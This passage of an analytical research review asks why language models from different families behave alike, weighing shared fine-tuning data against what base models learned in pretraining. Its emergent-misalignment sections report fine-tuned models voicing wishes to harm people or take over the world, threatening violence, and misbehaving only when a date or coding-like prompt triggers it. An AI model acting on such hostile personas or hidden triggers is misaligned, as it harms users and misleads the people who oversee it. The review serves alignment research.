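where d measures how far the models' answers differ. It is 0 if both models give every answer equally often, and 1 if they never give the same answer. An accuracy of 59.8% therefore means that d is at least 0.20, and 96.5% means at least 0.93. But d is an average over the requests in the test. Two models that behave identically on 99% of requests and completely differently on the other 1% would allow an accuracy of only 50.5%. UltraChat consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the experiment shows little about how the two models would handle a rare dangerous one.

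The opinions a model expresses also depend on its fine-tuning data. *Value Drifts* trained two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3 on either WildChat or Alpaca, then tested them with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's rate of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised that rate by only 1 point, but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model also became more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca.

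The contents of the datasets explain this well. In WildChat, 72% of the examples relevant to the test topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. *Value Drifts* suggests that WildChat is neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, two base models from different companies learned the same reticence from a third company's assistant.

Preference datasets had less effect on opinions. The researchers trained the fine-tuned models further on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, the two datasets most often mentioned in this dispute, and concluded that opinions barely moved. This is slightly overstated, because a preference method called SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points on UltraFeedback, although DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics reported. The researchers attribute the small shifts to the preference pairs,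 in which both answers usually take the same stance and differ in tone, length or style.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained the smaller Llama model on the same pairs with three methods. When the supporting answers were labelled as preferred, DPO made the model much more supportive of immigration and SimPO made it somewhat more so. PPO, the standard form of reinforcement learning with a reward model, did not change its stance, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

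Two models are therefore unlikely to acquire the same opinions just because their developers both used UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. Shared SFT text is a more likely cause. However, most of the detailed figures come from one small Llama model, and taking a stance on immigration is quite different from refusing to help with a crime.

### Cognitive biases

Base models matter more for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. A test might ask a model what share of a budget to allocate, first without a hint and then after asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means the model errs as people usually do.

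Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, scored models on 32 such biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

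The 32 scores place each model at a point in a space with 32 dimensions. The researchers then grouped the points by base model or by dataset and computed how well each grouping separated them. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group, and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The model's score is

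s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. A negative score means that models are typically closer to the other group than to their own.

The table also includes a check on other models and a version of the analysis that uses scores on individual test scenarios instead of one score per bias.

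| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, single scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, single scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model always gives the highest score, but even 0.104 is low. A common rule of thumb treats scores below about 0.25 as showing no substantial structure. On average, models with different base models were only 12% further apart than models with the same one. The difference was 4% when grouping by training data and 1% when grouping at random.

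A low score does not mean that the base model has little effect on every bias. Random variation adds to every distance, within groups as well as between them, and so pushes the score towards 0. There was a lot of it here. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their seed, yet on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, they scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averaging over seeds makes some patterns easier to see:

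| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect (changing a decision when the same facts are worded differently) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend on the base model and hardly at all on the dataset. Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) shows the opposite pattern. With 32 biases and this much noise, a few would seem to follow the data by chance, so the loss-aversion result is only a hint. Still, within the same models, the base model may matter more for some biases and the data more for others.

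The two base models barely differed on belief bias before fine-tuning. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. Their scores diverged after fine-tuning on the same data. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a latent bias, a tendency from pretraining that becomes visible only after fine-tuning. A test of a base model can therefore miss a difference that appears later.

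Several features of the design favour the base model as the explanation. The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because their existing assistant versions had opposite biases. The two models also have unusually different designs. T5 is an older model in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer, whereas OLMo has the decoder-only layout of Llama and Gemma. "Base model" here therefore covers architecture as well as pretraining text. The researchers also fine-tuned with LoRA, which may preserve more of the base model than full training would. Their versions only partly reproduced the biases of the original, fully trained assistants, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

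The check on Llama 2 and Mistral avoids LoRA by using six fully fine-tuned models that other groups released, each trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT. The pattern is the same, but six models are too few to establish it. They can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would arise by chance one time in ten.

The six models also differ in who trained them. One group trained all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so grouping by base model also separates that group's models from the rest. A supporter of the shared-data explanation could therefore attribute the result to that group's recipe. The main experiment avoids this problem because one team trained all twelve models.

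### Reward models

A reward model can inherit preferences too. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model, replacing its next-token predictions with a single score, and training it on preference pairs. Two studies tested whether this training overrides what the language model had already learned, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up an odd result from earlier work on two reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When they scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

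To see whether this was general, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the best. They used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The effect was medium-sized.

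The difference goes back to pretraining. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already gave these words different probabilities, in the same direction as the chat versions. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, the Llama model favored "Freedom" and the Gemma model favored "Love", relative to each other. The gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, starting from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Llama's scores rose for words such as "families" and Gemma's rose for words such as "choice", so the data made the models' scores more alike but didn't close the gap.

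The researchers also trained other pairs of models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Some publicly released reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues also cite work by Murthy and others in which differences between base models narrowed during training but did not disappear.

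The size of a dataset is only a rough guide to its effect on a given topic, because few of these comparisons are likely to have had much to do with love or freedom. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF has only 44,000 comparisons, but nearly all of them concern harm, so they could affect refusals much more strongly than 100,000 general comparisons affect the ranking of "Love".

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found that training overrode the base model. They took one answer, put "I am a woman." in front of one copy and "I am a man." in front of another, and measured which copy a model preferred. They also used statements about race and copies with no statement. A model that ignored the statements would choose each copy half the time.

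Before reward training, the language models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred "hispanic" to "white". The researchers then trained reward models on pairs of answers from Reddit forums, treating the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. Afterwards, every model in the comparison preferred the copy from "a woman" to the copy from "a man", and both to a copy with no statement. A Llama 2 model trained on a legal advice forum chose the "woman" copy over the one with no statement 98.8% of the time. For race, the trained models generally put "black" first, but agreed less closely than on gender.

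Different data produced different preferences. When Kumar and colleagues trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF instead, the models preferred answers with no statement about identity. This makes sense because AI models wrote the answers in that dataset and would have little reason to claim a gender or race. Kumar and colleagues also removed most of the bias by adding random identity statements to both answers in the Reddit pairs, so that the statements no longer predicted which answer was better. A Llama 2 model trained on these pairs was close to indifferent between "woman" and "man", but it now preferred no statement at all.

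The comparison before and after training is inexact because the researchers measured the untrained models by the probability of naming answer 1 or answer 2 as better, and the trained models by their reward scores. This difference in method could account for part of the change, but it would not explain why training on Reddit and on HH-RLHF shifted the same models in different directions.

The two studies also measured agreement differently. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at which copy a model prefers, while Christian and colleagues looked at how highly one model ranks a word compared with another. The Llama and Gemma reward models also agree in which kind of word they prefer, since both favoured communion over agency, though Llama did so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five for communion and none for agency, and the Llama models had 3.7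 for communion and 2.3 for agency. Kumar and colleagues' models also differed in the strength of their preferences after training. Across the seven models they trained on the legal advice forum, the average bias on the gender statements ranged from 0.36 to 0.48, where 0 is no bias and 0.5 is the maximum.

This explains only part of the conflict, because the models in Kumar and colleagues' study disagreed on direction before training and agreed afterward. They trained on forums with only around 10,000 examples each, whereas Llama and Gemma needed 100,000 comparisons in the other study.

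### When data outweigh the base model

One way to reconcile the five studies is to suppose that the shared data determine the behavior they demonstrate often and consistently, and that the base model determines the rest. This is an inference from the results, though the mathematics of preference training gives it some support.

As in the sycophancy example, the best solution in reinforcement learning multiplies the starting odds of answer A against answer B by exp(Δr/β). Training two base models against the same reward model, with the same drift penalty β, therefore multiplies their odds by the same factor. If one model's odds were nine times the other's at the start, they will still be nine times the other's at the end. But this ratio can matter much less after training, because a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 and a model with odds of 9,000 to 1 will both give answer A almost every time.

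The effect depends on how consistently raters prefer A. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, in a certain situation, model X starts out giving answer A 50% of the time and model Y 10% of the time. With these invented starting points, the formula gives:

| Raters preferring A | Model X gives A | Model Y gives A | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 52% | 69% | 20% | 49 |
| 55% | 88% | 45% | 43 |
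| 60% | 98% | 86% | 12 |
| 67% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 1 |

When raters have no preference, the models keep their original difference. A slight preference can widen it. When two-thirds of raters prefer A, the models become nearly indistinguishable. Shared preference data can therefore make models agree on one question and leave them far apart on another, even if nothing about the base models differs between the two questions.

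Real training stops short of the best solution, so the base model keeps more of its influence. The calculation also assumes that both developers use the same reward model. If each builds its own from its own language model, as companies normally do, Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the rewards will differ too. The base model then affects the outcome through both the starting odds and the reward scores.

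Most of the results fit this account. Every answer in UltraChat shows ChatGPT's style, so Llama and Gemma both learned it. WildChat's answers on contested topics were mostly neutral, and models trained on it became neutral. The pairs in UltraFeedback seldom contrasted two opinions, and models trained on it changed their opinions less. A question about the greatest thing in the world is presumably rare in preference data, and the base model's preference on that question persisted until the researchers used a lot of data. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few clear lessons about most cognitive biases, though Itzhak and colleagues did not count them.

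The bias towards "I am a woman." is harder to explain by shared training data. Kumar and colleagues describe the statements as a diagnostic device, not as typical of preference data, so thousands of Reddit answers probably didn't begin this way. Yet models with different starting preferences came to agree. Perhaps people on these forums often mention who they are when they speak from experience, and voters reward it. That would explain why the models preferred any statement to none, but not why they preferred women to men.

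The models may also have already associated women with the kind of advice Reddit voters like, and training on upvotes may have brought out this association in all of them. The agreement would then come partly from something the base models had in common, much as persona selection would predict. One could test this by retraining the reward models without any answers that reveal the writer's gender. If they still came to prefer "woman", explicit statements in the data could not be the reason.

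The reconciliation also risks becoming true by definition, because one can always explain agreement between models by saying the data showed the behaviour consistently, and disagreement by saying the data didn't cover it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the data before comparing the models. *Value Drifts* comes close by counting the neutral and supportive examples in each dataset, and the Olmo 3 study went further by predicting value changes from the DPO data before any training. A crossed experiment could use such a measurement to predict on which questions two base models will converge.

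### Differences between base models and the persona explanation

A lasting difference between base models is evidence against the claim that shared data fully explain behaviour. If Llama and Gemma are trained on the same comparisons and still rank "Freedom" differently, something other than the comparisons must be responsible. This difference doesn't support persona selection as an explanation of why models are alike, even though that theory also emphasises pretraining. For persona selection to explain the likeness, different base models would have to lead assistants towards the same behaviour, and in these experiments they led them towards different behaviour.

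A simple formula separates the two ideas. Write the score of a model built on base model i and trained on dataset j as

score = μ + bᵢ + dⱼ + e

where μ is the average over all the models, bᵢ is the effect of the base model, dⱼ is the effect of the data, and e is whatever remains. For the framing effect in OLMo and T5, μ is about 0.31. The base model adds or subtracts 0.19, and the dataset adds or subtracts only 0.02. Pretraining clearly matters more than fine-tuning data for the difference between these models. For loss aversion, where μ is about 0.06, the dataset adds or subtracts 0.12 and the base model only 0.01.

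Neither calculation identifies the source of μ, the part that matters to the dispute because the models have it in common. All four combinations of base model and dataset showed a positive framing effect, as people do. OLMo and T5 may both have learned it from human text, or Tulu-2 and Flan may both have taught it. The silhouette score cannot distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on distances between models, and μ cancels out of every distance. To attribute a common behaviour to pretraining, one needs instruction-tuning data that could not have produced it.

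Supporters of persona selection can say that training selected a helpful assistant in both Llama and Gemma, but with different preferences. This gives up the premise that the same persona brings the same other traits in every model. Applying the idea of a persona to a reward model's scores for single words would also be a stretch.

The lasting differences also do not weaken the shared-data explanation equally for every behaviour. They show that certain datasets failed to make models alike in how they rank a few words or how prone they are to certain errors. If assistants from different companies remain different in those respects, they have no similarity there to explain. Shared data could still be the main reason why the same assistants refuse the same requests.

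None of the five studies reports refusal rates as a main result. The closest measurement is the rate of neutral answers in *Value Drifts*, but an assistant that won't take sides on immigration may still help with a dangerous request. If the reconciliation holds for refusals, different base models trained on the same safety examples should agree on the flagrant cases that fill such datasets and keep more of their original differences on requests the examples rarely cover. The finished assistants that Li and colleagues tested show this pattern, but they were trained on different data, and the severity of the requests could also explain the pattern.

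## Similar behaviour that the training data do not show

When models behave alike in a way that none of their training examples show, copying cannot fully explain the similarity. The examples must have activated an association that the models already had, such as one between sabotaging someone's code and wishing people harm. According to persona selection, such associations come from pretraining text about people, so the case for it is strongest when the training examples do not show the shared behaviour.

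The argument has one gap, because earlier post-training can also create associations, and companies may have shared that training. To support persona selection, an experiment has to show that models from different families generalise in the same direction because of something they learned in pretraining.

### Emergent misalignment in different model families

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and training on secure code did not produce it.

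Other models and datasets have given very different rates:

| Model | Narrow training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical advice | about 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical advice | 0–9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |

The GPT figures come from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The Llama figure comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which reports a rate of zero before fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues measured the Qwen3 rates, which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) cite in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The studies used different questions, so small differences between their rates mean little. But the rate for the same Qwen model went from 0% to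 about 42% when the training data changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest comparison. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separate copies on secure code. Each copy completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy, in two runs with different random seeds. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

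| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect in either run. GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein also tested, did 2.38 points worse.

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size is the main factor. But there can't be a general threshold at that size, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice also misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, but this is weaker evidence of untrained behaviour because such advice is close to the test's questions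 about harm and safety.

Schreiber and Goldstein did not test Gemma. Training on bad code or bad advice can make models from different families harmful in other ways, but many models barely change, and results differ widely even among Qwen models. Persona selection did not predict where this effect would be missing, though a supporter of the theory could say that smaller models have learned less distinct characters.

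The timing also fits the theory poorly. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which its other answers were still normal. If it wrote bad code because it had taken on a malicious character, its code and its other answers should have changed at about the same time. It seems to have imitated the examples first and generalised only with further training.

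### What the data and the base model contribute

Within each comparison, the models from different families received the same narrow dataset. If a Qwen and a DeepSeek model both turn hostile after training on the same insecure code, the shared dataset is part of the reason they behave alike. One way to reduce its influence is to vary the data.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, from car maintenance to law. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned to a similar degree, and more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. The specific content of the answers therefore matters little. However, the researchers generated all the answers in the same way, and they suspect this is why the levels of misalignment were so similar.

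All these datasets still teach the model to give people harmful answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of questions about art, music and literature, with answers that express odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also produced emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The model cannot have been copying harmful answers, because the dataset contained none. Perhaps it took the strange answers as a sign of a perverse or insincere speaker, as persona selection would suggest.

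But different bad datasets don't always change a model internally in the same way. The three datasets of bad advice that shifted a model's values alike, described earlier, all used a similar format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the format of its training data, from requests for advice to coding tasks or the reverse, and misalignment dropped significantly. The paper also looked for the internal direction that separates a misaligned model from the original. In an Olmo 3.1 model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but suppressing the direction from a copy trained on insecure code increased it. If each direction stands for a character, the two datasets did not select the same character.

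In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the base model's contribution from that of the data. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 assistants on several narrow datasets and compared their answers, question by question, with those of the pretrained model. Harmlessness scores before post-training and after narrow fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.30, both on 320 questions about harmful subjects and on 1,414 ordinary questions. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions.

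The model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, were more informative and predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in the later scores. Different narrow datasets also produced different patterns of scores from the same assistant. Questions tended to shift more like the training prompts when their internal representations overlapped more with those of the prompts.

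These figures show that the model's starting point influences which questions get harmful answers, but not that it does so through a persona. Some questions may lead any model to give harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest the right control, a comparison with the pretrained model of another family, but they did not run it. They used only Qwen in this part of their work.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the results from one of their datasets. To rule out subliminal learning, they collected answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers made the model broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent. A character who gives good chemistry advice has no obvious reason to be malicious. Fine-tuning on human answers may instead have weakened the assistant's earlier safety training.

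The clearest evidence that pretraining matters comes from an artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained models on synthetic tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version, then fine-tuned them on the misaligned version of a single task. For a hard task, the change spread further to other tasks when the pretraining data had contained more of the misaligned version. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This fits the persona selection claim that fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, although the tasks don't involve anything like a human character.

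### Damage to earlier safety training

Most of the models in these experiments had already been post-trained on similar safety data, which makes an explanation without personas possible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training and the model's older behaviour returns. If so, models that had learned the same caution from the same kind of data would lose it in the same way.

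Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this. Models that scored higher before fine-tuning fell further, with a correlation of −0.60, though they warn that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. In the models that became misaligned, insecure code did much more damage than secure code, which is evidence against a purely general erosion. The Qwen assistants also did not simply return to their pretrained state. On the questions about harmful subjects, all seven misaligned models that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested scored significantly differently from the pretrained model.

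Base models allow a more direct test because they have no safety training to lose. Two models in Schreiber and Goldstein's table, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, are explicitly base models. Llama-3.1-70B seems to be one too, since the paper adds "Instruct" to the name of the smaller Llama's assistant version. Each of the three became significantly misaligned in one of two runs. The DeepSeek pair allows the best comparison. The average effect was 3.74 points in the assistant and 1.82 in the base model, so about half of the effect appeared without any assistant training by the developer.

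This is the best evidence here that emergent misalignment does not depend on shared post-training, but it is thin because it comes from one matched pair and one significant run. The hostile character could also have come from chatbot conversations in the pretraining text.

### Old bird names

A clearer example is the model that Betley and colleagues trained on archaic bird names, which then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. One of its answers was that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. A list of bird names contains nothing about the number of states, and a company's safety data is very unlikely to link the two, so the model must have learned the link in pretraining.

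In the same work, a model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil one of the first film when told it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set. This behaviour came from knowledge of the films that the training examples did not provide.

Neither result needs the full persona selection theory to explain it. Living in the 19th century is not a character trait, and the bird model may have inferred only that it was continuing an old document. A broader theory, in which fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of where a text comes from, would explain this case without giving characters a special role. The distinction matters less for a comparison between companies, because any large pretraining corpus contains the same American history and famous films. Models from different families could plausibly make the same inference without sharing any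 post-training data.

### The same answers after a different request

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the answers. Betley and colleagues had already found that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the request presented it as educational. Tan and colleagues used a more general method, in which they put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, fine-tuned the model, and removed the instruction for testing. Misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, on data that taught them to cheat at tasks, and on data that expressed odd tastes in art and music. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1, but the method also worked on a Qwen model.

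The meaning of the instruction affects what models learn. If models only copied answers, they should have learned the same thing with or without the instruction. They might instead have learned to give these answers only when the instruction was present, but then any distinctive instruction should have worked. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string of characters and a placebo about writing code, which closely resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention the errors. Neither prevented misalignment.

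Persona selection explains this by what each answer implies about its author. To use invented numbers, if a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into ordinary code 50% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time, an example with a hole multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the careful one by 50. If the user asked for the hole, the malicious programmer might comply 90% of the time and the careful one 80%, so the same code multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

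A fuller shared-data account can explain it without characters. SFT lowers −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the training answer. If the whole answer counts as a single choice, each step raises the answer's score in proportion to

1 − p

A model that would write the insecure code only 5% of the time gets a push of 0.95. If an instruction raises this to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, so there is less change to carry over to other prompts. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the instruction makes the answer less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Another group's paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to prevent it better afterwards, which both accounts would predict.

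Another experiment suggests that the mechanism is not specific to characters. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in English but often still used capitals. Inoculation worked in much the same way as for malice, even though it isn't obvious what kind of person writes in capitals.

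In the other experiment, researchers first taught a Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction at keeping Spanish out of the model's later answers, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The model had learned to associate Bob with Spanish entirely through fine-tuning. Inoculation therefore depends on what a model has already learned, but the model need not have learned it in pretraining.

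The model can also still produce the inoculated behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added the instruction to only part of the data and left a small clean set showing the desired behaviour. This reduced leakage, but the model still misbehaved on request. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers reduced misalignment to 0.1% on the standard questions, but the model still sometimes gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that diluting bad data with good data can hide misalignment in the same way.

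These leftover behaviours would be surprising if training selected one character for all purposes. They fit equally well with the weaker version of persona selection, in which the weight on each character depends on the conversation, and with a learned habit tied to coding prompts. Two companies' assistants can therefore look equally safe on standard questions and still differ on prompts that resemble some part of their training data.

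### The Assistant Axis

Behaviour after narrow fine-tuning gives only indirect evidence of a common character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for one in the activations of three models from different families (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they asked 240 questions under each of five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that did not fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

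Lu and colleagues then searched for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. Each model's ordinary assistant persona lay close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average for the other roles.

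The families agreed closely on this first direction, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. Gemma's third direction was nearly unrelated to the others'. The traits closest to the assistant also differed: calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, patient and diplomatic in Llama. These results are good evidence that all three families have a similar broad type of persona, but they also suggest that personas of this type can differ considerably.

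To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on text that the finished assistant had written in the various roles. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the finished assistant. This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles in the same way when it reads them, but the test does not show how it would play them.

In a second test, the researchers took the axis from the finished Gemma and Llama assistants and added it at different strengths to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each base model openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each strength. Steering towards the assistant end made the models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. The models also described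 themselves more often as friendly or kind. Gemma's self-descriptions became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Google and Meta released the two base models in mid-2024, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text could include ChatGPT conversations. Lu and colleagues think the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with AI during post-training. The continuations about therapists and consultants support this, although an opening such as "My job is to" already suggests a human speaker. The same test on a model with older pretraining text, such as Pythia, would be more convincing.

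### Revealing a preference or installing a new one

Researchers can control which metaphors a model sees, so metaphors allow a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning brings out something already present. Jiang and colleagues had found that most assistants describe time as a river. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to trace such agreement back to the base models.

They first put the same 100 open-ended questions to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training. Largely the same questions drew the most uniform answers at both points. So most of the uniformity was in place before any preference training, but it could have come from either the SFT data or the base model.

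Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "[topic] is a [image]" but did not mention the five test topics or their usual images. The model still had a favourite image for most topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers for hope varied more. Across the five topics, the most common image appeared in an average of 39% of answers. The fine-tuning examples could not have supplied these images, so the preference must have come from the base model.

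The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12%. For time, the sixth image was a thief, which is still a familiar metaphor. A third version used implausible images of food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not adopt any of these. It still described time as a river in 48% of its answers, even though the test used the same request as the training example. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA gave the same result.

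Repeating the implausible metaphor in the training data changed this. Fortier and colleagues tested repetition only for time, and with five to seven copies the model began to call time a sandwich. Their summary, that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, is therefore too strong. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training examples, but training went through the whole dataset 14 times, so the model had seen even the single copy, which had not been enough, 14 times.

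The fine-tuning experiments used only one base model. To compare model families, Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models without any further training. The models gave varied answers when asked only to complete a metaphor. Their answers became much more uniform when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might. The table shows each model's most common image under this second prompt.

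| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

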